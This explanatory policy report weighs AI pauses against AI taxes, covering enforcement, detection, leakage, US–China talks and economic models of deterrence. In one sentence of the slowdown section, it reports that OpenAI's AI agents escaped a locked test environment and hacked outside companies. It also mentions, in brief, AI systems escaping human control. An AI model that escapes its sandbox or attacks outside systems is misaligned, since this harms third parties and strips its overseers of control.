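# Enforcing Technology Moratoria and Technology Taxes

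## Moratoria and taxes as ways to hold back a technology

A moratorium forbids a defined activity for a set or open-ended time. An economic instrument leaves the activity legal but changes its price through a tax, a fee, a tariff or tradable permits. Governments have long used both. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and held off until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Sweden has taxed carbon emissions since 1991. In 2026 both ideas came up for artificial intelligence (AI), where people usually call a moratorium a "pause". Whether either would hold AI back depends largely on whether anyone could enforce it, and the two require different kinds of enforcement.

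A moratorium requires firms to stop an activity or keep it below a threshold. A pause on AI training (the computation that produces a model), for example, might cover only runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power, or compute. Firms have little to calculate, but the government has to define what is prohibited, detect violations and punish them. A tax lets firms do as much as they like, provided they measure the taxed activity, report the figure and pay. The government has to choose a tax base, meaning something it can count, such as tons of carbon, chips or a firm's receipts. It then has to set a rate and audit the returns. It also gives up some control over the result, since firms decide how far to cut back in response to the tax.

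### Why firms and governments do not hold back on their own

The textbook case for a moratorium or a tax starts from an externality, an effect of an activity on people who are not party to it. Suppose a firm expects to earn $100 million from a new system that costs $60 million to build and does $70 million of harm to strangers. The firm builds it because it makes a $40 million profit and doesn't bear the harm, but society as a whole loses $30 million. A tax equal to the harm, called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, turns that profit into a loss, so the firm drops the project. A second firm, whose system would earn $150 million at the same cost and with the same harm, pays the tax and still makes $20 million. A moratorium stops both firms, even though the second system would earn more than its building cost and harm combined.

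The tax looks better as long as the government knows that the harm is $70 million and can collect the money. Neither assumption is safe if the harm is people losing control of the technology, because nobody has a credible estimate of that harm and a firm that caused it could hardly pay afterwards.

The next difficulty is free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without sharing the cost. It arises mostly between countries. Suppose ten countries could each restrain a dangerous industry at a cost of 10 to themselves, and each country's restraint makes all ten safer by an amount worth 3 to each. If all ten do it, each comes out 20 ahead. A country that quits while the other nine continue comes out 27 ahead. Every country therefore has a reason to quit, but if they all do, none of them gains anything.

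A race is worse, because the country or company that holds back also loses ground to a rival that does not. This is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, and journalists have applied the term to AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would rather that both stop than that both race. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted in Deseret News (2026), feared an international version in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together."

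Some of what the companies' leaders have said fits a milder problem than a prisoner's dilemma. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Anthropic head Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. People who mean this would rather stop together than race ahead alone, but they need assurance that the others will stop. For them, verification (checking that others keep an agreement) might be most of the answer. In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification only exposes cheating, and someone still has to make cheating unprofitable. It is hard to tell from outside which situation the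 companies are in, since it is easy to promise to stop if everyone else stops first.

### Five tasks for any restraint

A rule that holds back a technology has to define what it restrains, detect breaches, penalize them, deal with parties it doesn't bind, and remain in force. Anton Leicht describes four of these requirements in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He thinks an AI slowdown would need an agreed standard for "paced" development, a way to evaluate compliance, a government that turns the standard into law so that nobody defects, and then an international version.

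Definition is harder than it sounds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. In their summary of 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release, which survives in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, had a narrower phrase: a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. (Both versions also covered systems able to disempower humanity.)

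The change of verb could determine whether the ban covers products already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the first announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks. If Brockman was right, the first wording arguably outlawed Astra, and the second probably did not. Neither wording gives an inspector a number to check. A tax on chips or receipts does, though that number may be only loosely related to the danger.

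To detect a breach of a moratorium, regulators have to find an activity that a firm is hiding. A firm that cheats on a tax usually admits to the activity and hides only part of it, and its suppliers and customers also hold records. The best-known proposal for AI is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, independent outsiders who work inside a company with access to its models, logs, processes and internal communications. Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, thinks tools of this kind are essential but warned that the science is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

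A government's power over its own firms differs most from its power over other governments in the penalties it can enforce. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need federal authorization to develop or distribute the most advanced models, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a dangerous system off the internet or shut it down. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) lists the penalties as fines, prison terms of up to 20 years for reckless violations, loss of the authorization to operate, and forfeiture of assets and intellectual property. A state with courts and police can enforce these penalties. The US government has already held back particular models without any new law. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI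 had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

Governments don't have the legal authority over each other that they have over firms. If a state breaks an international pause, the others can raise tariffs, cut off its supply of chips or resume the activity themselves, but each response also hurts the state that uses it, and resuming ends the pause. Under an international rule, each government therefore has to police its own firms and convince the other governments that it is doing so. A pact among companies alone is weaker still. Its members cannot fine or jail one another, some large developers may never join, and Leicht noted the argument that the US president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating at all.

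Leakage undermines a restraint when an activity moves to places where the restraint does not apply. Sanders tried to deal with this in an earlier bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026, which would halt the construction of new data centers. According to the summary in Legisletter's *S. 4214*, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips and related hardware to any country without comparable rules. A tax can address leakage with a border adjustment, a charge on imports equal to the tax that domestic producers pay.

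US controls on selling AI chips to China give some idea of how leaky such barriers can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers. The Commerce Department moved against it only on 16 November 2026. A week later the department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

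The same controls show that keeping a restriction in place is a separate task, since one administration changed direction on them twice in under a year. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. By November, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, the administration was tightening the rules again, and members of both parties wanted Congress to go further. Deciding when a temporary rule should end is a further problem. Sanders's data center moratorium would last until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026), which could happen next year or not at all.

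### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI companies to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. By 2026 many of the people making such demands worked at the companies. In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. By mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatories.

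The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. This was less than the headlines implied, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they had not called for a stop or a pause. They were asking for the means of enforcement before anyone had settled on a rule.

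Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed the embedded evaluators, and leaders of several other companies joined his call for a slower pace. The governments that would have to act were less receptive. President Trump indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Singer attributed the Chinese reply to the rivalry and thought it could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behavior in their own models. This forecast is plausible, but nothing in Beijing's public position yet supports it.

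The Sanders–Casar bill is the strictest proposal before Congress. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Some current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. On the day of the announcement, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, objected that a ban would give up the chance for more capable AI to speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). This is the same complaint as the one about the second firm in the example above. Supporters would answer that one catastrophe would outweigh all these benefits.

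The bill has stayed in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. The next Congress will be friendlier, since Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Those margins fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so a pause that Trump opposes would still need many Republican votes. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in late November for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, but the measures furthest along are more modest. One bill under revision, the FRONTIER Act, would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. These are tools for detection, and the bill does not yet set a limit. Lawmakers also proposed a growing number of taxes on AI over the year, including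 taxes on computing.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk. On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear what would count as an incident. As of 17 November, before the first talks, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

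Even this small arrangement needs the two layers described above. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The dialogue sets no limits on AI development and includes no verification or enforcement. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a defense-policy outlet, classed it as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The model for such measures is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They can be useful, as when Barack Obama used the hotline in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. They are also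 easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. The same analysis is pessimistic about real arms control for AI, because cheating is hard to detect, states are reluctant to disclose what they have, and neither power knows how much military advantage it would be giving up.

Little happened in November to change that judgment. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged their countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global regulation. Fox News nonetheless reported Trump as saying that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The nearest thing to a limit came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott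 Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Bessent said that it would not affect competition between the two countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

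## Limiting the amount or raising the price

Firms cheat on limits and on taxes in different ways, but it helps to first know what each policy would achieve if every firm complied.

If a government knew exactly what restraint would cost firms and how much harm it would prevent, a limit and a tax would give the same result. The government could order the best amount of restraint, or set the tax at which firms would choose that amount. In practice it has to guess at the costs. With a limit, it gets the restraint it ordered, but this may cost far more than expected. With a tax, no firm spends more on a unit of restraint than the tax it saves, but the total amount of restraint may be too high or too low.

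### Prices versus quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which of these surprises does more damage. A planner in his model chooses how much of something good to have. For pollution this would be clean air, and for a technology it would be restraint, such as computing that firms forgo. The marginal cost is what one more unit of restraint costs. It rises with a slope of c, because firms give up their least valuable projects first. The marginal benefit is the harm that one more unit prevents. It falls with a slope of b, because the first units remove the worst of the danger. The planner's estimate of marginal cost may be wrong, and σ² is the variance of that error, meaning its average square. The expected advantage of a price over a limit is then:

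σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

A tax does better than a limit when marginal costs rise faster than marginal benefits fall, and a limit does better when they rise more slowly.

Suppose c = 2 and σ² = 4, with the marginal cost equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the estimate. Under a limit, firms deliver the planned amount in both cases. Under a tax, they deliver one unit less than planned if the marginal cost is high and one unit more if it is low, which lowers their costs by 1 on average. But a missing unit loses more benefit than an extra unit gains, so this variation also lowers the benefit to society by b/2 on average. If b = 0.5, the loss of benefit is 0.25 and the tax is better by 0.75. If b = 6, the loss is 3 and the limit is better by 2.

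A danger threshold is an extreme case of a high b. Suppose that training runs up to a certain size are harmless, but larger ones may produce a system that nobody can control. Slightly too little restraint then risks a catastrophe, while slightly too much adds almost nothing to safety. Weitzman gave the examples of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming and an emergency airlift, where ordering the planes is better than announcing a price for flights and hoping that enough arrive. He also noted that as b becomes very large, or c gets close to zero, the loss from choosing a tax grows without bound, whereas a tax is far better than a limit only under a narrow set of conditions. A planner who is unsure of both slopes therefore has some reason to prefer a limit.

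Climate change is close to the opposite case. The damage depends on all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and emissions over five or ten years are a tiny fraction of that stock. So each ton that firms avoid in that time is worth about as much as the one before, and b is near zero. Economists who have studied the problem this way strongly favor taxes, according to Weitzman's *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018).

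Two refinements in the 1974 article strengthen the case for limits on AI over a tax, and the first concerns the number of firms. When there are many firms whose costs vary independently, a tax has an extra advantage, because the firms that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. This advantage shrinks if the firms' costs rise and fall together. The few companies at the frontier of AI buy similar chips and use similar methods, so they are probably closer to a single firm than to the thousands of polluters that a carbon tax covers.

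The other refinement concerns uncertainty about harm, which the formula leaves out because it reduces the benefits of a tax and a limit equally unless harm and cost tend to rise together. They may well do so for AI. A model that turns out far more capable than expected is worth more to its developer, which makes restraint more expensive, and is probably also more dangerous. Firms facing a fixed tax would then hold back least when restraint matters most. If s is the covariance between the errors in estimated harm and cost (a measure of how closely they move together), the advantage of a tax over a limit falls by s/c. In the example with b = 0.5, a covariance of 1.5 would eliminate the tax's lead of 0.75.

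None of this shows how well either instrument works in practice. Weitzman deliberately left monitoring and enforcement out of his model and listed them among the practical considerations that might outweigh its result.

### Sudden and gradual harms from AI

Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), a blog essay, applies the same reasoning to AI. Calero prefers caps for catastrophic misuse and AI systems that escape control, because these harms are sudden and either happen or don't. He prefers taxes for unemployment and other strains on society, which grow more smoothly with the use of AI.

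He also gives a practical reason. A government that wants to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) can simply forbid them. With a tax, it would have to guess how much companies are willing to pay. If the rate is too low, the runs go ahead, and if it is high enough to stop them all, the tax loses its flexibility. A cap that is too tight, however, may do far more damage to the industry than the government intended.

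A tax is supposed to spare the most valuable projects. But Calero notes in a footnote that the companies willing to pay the most may also be the ones creating the most risk, an exception that seems important enough to belong in the main text. If the main danger comes from AI systems that speed up AI research, the developers closest to building them have the most to gain and will pay almost any tax.

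The case for caps is weaker if nobody knows where the danger begins. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units of computing. Each additional unit adds the same 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so expected harm rises in a straight line and b is zero. Weitzman's formula then favors a tax, even though the harm is sudden. But if the catastrophe is bad enough, a 1 percent chance of it outweighs the value of any company's project, and the correct tax would stop all of them.

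### Learning whether a technology is safe

So far the risk has been fixed, but people also learn about a technology over time, which can be a reason to go slowly even if it may turn out to be harmless. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of this. Their economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability the new technology will lead to a disaster at an unknown date. The sectors that are using it then suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them cannot switch back. (One of their examples is schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that these harm learning.)

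Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, people start with a 20 percent belief that a disaster is coming and expect that, if so, it will take 20 years to arrive. After 20 quiet years the belief falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to let the least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology first and the others later. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

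In the model, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, but only if its potential damage is large. Faster growth makes a disaster worse because the damage scales with capability. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the potential damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Left to themselves, firms adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A government can correct this fully with a tax on using the technology, provided that it can set a different rate for each sector. The right tax is:

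μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The difference δ − γ is the damage to society minus the damage to the firm, Q is the quality of the new technology, g is the growth rate of Q, and ρ is the discount rate. The paper sets μ = 0.2, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.04. For a sector that would do damage worth four times its output, half of it borne by its firm, the tax starts at about 71 percent of output if g is 2.6 percent, and falls to about 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster. If g is 3.8 percent, the tax starts at five times output, which no firm would pay, so it amounts to a ban.

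Setting a separate tax for each sector takes a great deal of information. A single rate is easier to set, but it works perfectly only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. They suggest that this order would be wrong for AI-generated disinformation, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms would be among the first to adopt under any uniform tax.

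A ban can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. The government lets low-damage sectors adopt it freely and forbids it in high-damage ones until a set date, an arrangement the paper calls a regulatory sandbox. Some version of this always beats having no regulation, and combining it with a uniform tax does better than either alone. A ban doesn't necessarily beat a uniform tax, but it has the advantage in sectors where the danger falls mostly on outsiders.

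The model fits limits on using AI better than it fits a pause on training it. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it, and it does no damage where nobody uses it. That describes disinformation or cyberattacks better than it describes a system that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory. The model also assumes that society learns about the risks at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. If people can only discover the risks by using it, they would learn much less during a ban that lasts until a set date, and the paper suggests that regulators might then want a few sectors to experiment.

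Other economists have objected to fixing a rule in advance. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), finds that making firms liable for harm after the event does better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. Liability suits harms that a company can afford to compensate, which excludes the worst ones. Choi and Connell, in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026), argue against a fixed AI tax because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive, and a tax designed for one outcome does large damage in the other. They propose a rate that follows real wages, taxing automation when wages fall and subsidizing it when they rise. Their rule deals only with the labor market, so a company that pushed wages up with an extremely dangerous model could collect a subsidy for it.

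### The first company does most of the harm

A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage to the climate as one, so it makes sense to charge each the same amount per ton of carbon dioxide. Frontier AI may be different, because the first company to train a model more capable than any before it creates a new danger, and later companies that train a similar model add less to it.

Suppose the pioneer stands to make a profit of $40 million and does $70 million of harm. Nine imitators then train the same kind of model, each making $10 million and doing $5 million of harm, which brings the total harm to $115 million. A tax that spreads this evenly over ten equally large training runs charges each company $11.5 million. That is more than each imitator's profit, so all nine drop out, although each would have done more good than harm. The pioneer pays the tax and goes ahead, although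 it does more harm than good.

A government could instead tax a model according to how far it exceeds the best existing one and exempt models that are well behind. It would then need a measure of capability, which is much harder to audit than a count of chips or operations. Few companies would owe the tax, since perhaps five, and at most about twenty, can push the frontier forward. A tax is attractive mainly because it coordinates huge numbers of people whose costs the government doesn't know. With so few companies, officials could examine each large training run and decide whether to license it rather than rely on a tax.

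This objection is strong against a flat tax on computing, but it probably understates the harm imitators do. Every additional company with a dangerous model is another target for thieves and another possible source of misuse, and rivals close behind the leader push it to move faster. Calero notes that a cap on each company's computing holds back only the leaders and lets the others catch up, which makes some risks worse. A cap deals with the pioneer better than a flat tax does, but neither deals with the pioneer and its followers equally well.

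### How much delay a tax buys

Even a tax that works as intended might buy little time if the technology is getting cheaper quickly. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget M and wants a capability that costs C today, and better chips and methods divide this cost by k every year. After T years the capability costs C/kᵀ, so the developer can afford it once kᵀ reaches C/M. A tax at rate t multiplies the cost by 1 + t, so kᵀ has to reach (1 + t)C/M instead. Taking logarithms and subtracting the two dates gives the delay in years:

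ln(1 + t) / ln(k)

The delay does not depend on C or M, so it is the same for cheap and expensive capabilities. A 100 percent tax causes a delay of 0.63 years (7.6 months) if costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, or 0.39 years (4.6 months) if they fall by a factor of 6. Doubling the price of frontier AI would therefore delay it by roughly as long as the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

The delay also happens only once. A constant tax pushes every milestone back by the same few months, so progress is as fast as it was before. If k = 3, delaying a capability by five years would require a tax rate of about 24,200 percent. To halve the pace of progress, the government would have to multiply the taxed price by 1.73 every year, which would bring the rate to about 1,460 percent after five years. Calero makes a similar point without the formula, arguing that companies are willing to pay more as AI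 becomes more useful, so the restraint gradually weakens.

The most questionable assumption is that budgets are fixed. If developers' budgets double every year while costs fall by a factor of 3, a 100 percent tax delays them by only 4.6 months, the same as if budgets were fixed and costs fell by a factor of 6. A tax on chips alone has a smaller effect than a tax on all costs. If chips are half the cost, budgets are fixed and k = 3, a 100 percent chip tax raises the total cost by 50 percent and delays developers by 4.4 months. A tax could also cause a longer delay than the formula predicts. AI companies use their revenue to attract investment and pay for research, so a tax that reduces revenue might slow the growth of their budgets. It would then reduce the pace of progress as well as the starting point, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

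A fixed cap on the computing in each training run slows progress, because cheaper chips and bigger budgets no longer allow larger runs. Better methods would still let developers get more from a run of the permitted size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past innovations in methods, calculates how many of them developers could still have made under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

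Calero is more hopeful about a cap on all the computing that a company uses for research. Final training runs make up only about 10 percent of the total, according to an estimate for one company in one year, and some discoveries work only at a large scale. His example is reasoning models, because the method behind them would have achieved little with a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. These positions are partly compatible, because many small ideas may need little computing while a few important ones need a lot. A cap that holds for years also lets unused advances in chips and methods accumulate, which could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the cap ends.

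### What carbon prices have achieved

The best evidence on what prices do in practice comes from carbon. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4 percent lower than they would have been without the price. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and correcting for this bias lowered the average to 6.8 percent. For the 17 schemes with a statistically significant effect, the reductions ranged from 5 to 21 percent, or from 4 to 15 percent after the correction.

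These schemes reduced emissions even though most of the prices were low. Neither the price level nor the choice between a tax and a trading scheme explained why some did better than others. Eight pilot schemes in China, all with average prices below $8 a ton, cut emissions by 13.1 percent. The European Union's trading scheme averaged $20 and achieved 7.3 percent, and British Columbia's tax averaged $18 and achieved 5.4 percent. China's schemes probably did better because cuts were cheaper to make there and firms took even a small price as a sign that the government was serious. The largest reduction, 21 percent, came from a scheme for power plants in the northeastern United States with an average price of only $3, but it began around the time that the shale boom made natural gas cheap.

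The rate of a tax can still matter. About 91 percent of the variation in carbon prices was between schemes, which also differ in many other ways, so the data could hardly show what happens when one government raises its own price. The evidence on fuel is clearer. In the long run, a 1 percent increase in the price of a fuel reduces its use by between 0.31 and 0.85 percent. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged 46 percent of the carbon pricing studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, but leaving those out barely changed the average.

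Green's earlier review, *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* (2021), covered 37 studies and found that carbon prices generally reduce emissions by between 0 and 2 percent a year, and that taxes do better than trading schemes. The difference between this result and the later review's is smaller than it looks, because Green's figure is a yearly rate, while the later one compares the level of emissions with and without the price. A reduction of 1 percent a year adds up to 6.8 percent after seven years.

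Cuts of this size are useful for carbon, where emissions change slowly, but they would matter much less for AI. If the effective computing available to developers triples every year, having 10.4 percent less at any given time puts them only about five weeks behind.

A much higher price would presumably do more, but there is little direct evidence. The 2024 review found fewer than ten studies of schemes with an average price above $30 a ton, and its search for studies ended in March 2022. In *Carbon pricing works*, a press release on the review, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research acknowledged that the data did not yet reflect the recent sharp rise in carbon prices.

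## What a cheater gains

A ban or a tax deters a firm only if cheating costs more than it earns. Economists usually treat cheating as a bet. Let G be what a firm gains by breaking a ban, p the chance that the government catches it, and F the penalty if that happens. The firm's average net gain from breaking the ban is G − pF, so it breaks the ban if G is greater than pF.

Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, applied this reasoning to a taxpayer who decides how much income to declare. They based the fine on the amount of income hidden. The economist Shlomo Yitzhaki soon based it on the unpaid tax instead, which gives a simpler rule. Suppose the fine is s times the unpaid tax. Someone who hides a dollar of tax pays nothing if nobody notices and 1 + s dollars if the auditors do, which happens with probability p. The average payment is p(1 + s) dollars, while an honest taxpayer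 pays one dollar, so evasion pays on average if p(1 + s) is below 1. Cautious taxpayers hide less than bold ones, but when this condition holds, even they gain from hiding a little, because the risk on a very small sum hardly matters to them.

### Penalties for firms

Suppose a technology is worth $100 million to a firm and the government catches one cheater in five, so p = 0.2. To deter the firm from breaking a ban, the penalty has to be at least $500 million. If the firm instead owes a $20 million tax, it saves only $20 million by cheating. A fine of four times the tax, or $80 million, is then enough to deter it, which brings the total owed if caught to $100 million, including the unpaid tax.

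Under both rules, the penalty has to be 1/p times what the firm gains by cheating. The tax is easier to enforce only because the firm has less to gain, and this advantage shrinks as the tax rises:

| Rule | Gain from cheating | Smallest penalty that deters it (with unpaid tax) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $20 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Tax of $50 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Tax of $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
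| Tax of $150 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Ban | $100 million | $500 million |

A firm that owed $150 million on a project worth $100 million would drop the project rather than pay, so it can't gain more than $100 million by cheating. A tax high enough to stop a project is therefore as tempting to evade as a ban, and delaying AI by several years would take a tax that high.

A high tax does keep two smaller advantages over a ban. First, the government can set the fine without knowing what the technology is worth. If it catches one evader in five, a fine of four times the unpaid tax is enough to deter every firm at every tax rate. To set the penalty for breaking a ban, it has to guess the value of the most tempting project. If a technology that looked worth $100 million turns out to be worth $1 billion, a penalty of $500 million is far too small. Second, the fine grows with the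 offense. A flat penalty for breaking a ban gives a firm that has already gone over the limit no reason to stop there, although legislators can fix this by tying the penalty to the size of the breach.

No fine can take more from a firm than it owns. If the firm in the example has only $200 million, fines will deter it from breaking a ban only if the chance of detection is at least 50 percent, while a 10 percent chance is enough to deter it from evading the $20 million tax. Prison sentences for executives and better inspection would both help. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), on-site inspectors could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. If they raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, a penalty of about $111 million would be enough to enforce the ban.

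All this assumes the firm is after ordinary profits. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *5 Plan A scenarios*, points out that legal liability works less well on laboratories that don't intend to have a product and just want to build superintelligence. A tax on receipts has the same weakness, because a company with no sales owes nothing. A ban on training covers such a laboratory, but its founders may expect the system to be worth more than anything a court could take from them.

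### The race between governments

A court can make a firm pay a fine, but no authority has that power over governments. According to an analysis of environmental treaties published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, an injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept the punishment. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it in its own interest to keep them.

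Suppose that two countries each decide, once and at the same time, whether to pause a technology or race ahead. The first number in each cell is what country A gets and the second is what country B gets:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains 1 by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both paused. A penalty of 2 for racing would solve the problem, but there is nobody to impose it. With the penalty, racing against a country that pauses would be worth 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from pausing. Racing against a country that races would be worth −1, which is less than the 0 from pausing.

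Some advocates of a slowdown think the real payoffs are better than this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, claiming that China would have strong incentives to agree if the United States slowed down first and offered a reciprocal audit, since advanced AI threatens to destabilize both countries.

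If this is right, racing alone might be worth only 2 instead of 4. A treaty would then mainly have to reassure each country that the other will pause, which is a problem of coordination rather than enforcement. In a 2016 article, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett found that states generally struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate relatively easily.

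Even with the original payoffs, cooperation is possible if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each values a payoff next year at 90 percent of the same payoff this year. If both pause forever, each gets a total value of 30. If A cheats, it gets 4 in the first year, but B then races in every later year, so A gets only 1 a year and its total value is 13. The prospect of a permanent race can therefore deter cheating without a court. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, this simple model has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. On this view, the main use of institutions is to tell members who has complied, so that the others know when to retaliate.

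But a government gains by cheating if the first year is worth more than 21 to it, and breakout could be worth far more than that. If a year of secret training produced a system that could disarm every rival, there might be no later years in which to punish anyone. An impatient government is easier to tempt. If it values next year half as much as this year, any first-year payoff above 5 is enough. Dasdan (2025) argues in a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that AI development lacks the conditions that make repeated cooperation work: patient players, a game that goes on indefinitely, and the ability of each player to see what the others do.

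The threat of a permanent race is also not entirely credible. Such a race would give B only 1 a year instead of 3, so after a breach both countries would do better to forgive and start again. A government that expects to be forgiven has much less to fear from cheating.

### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

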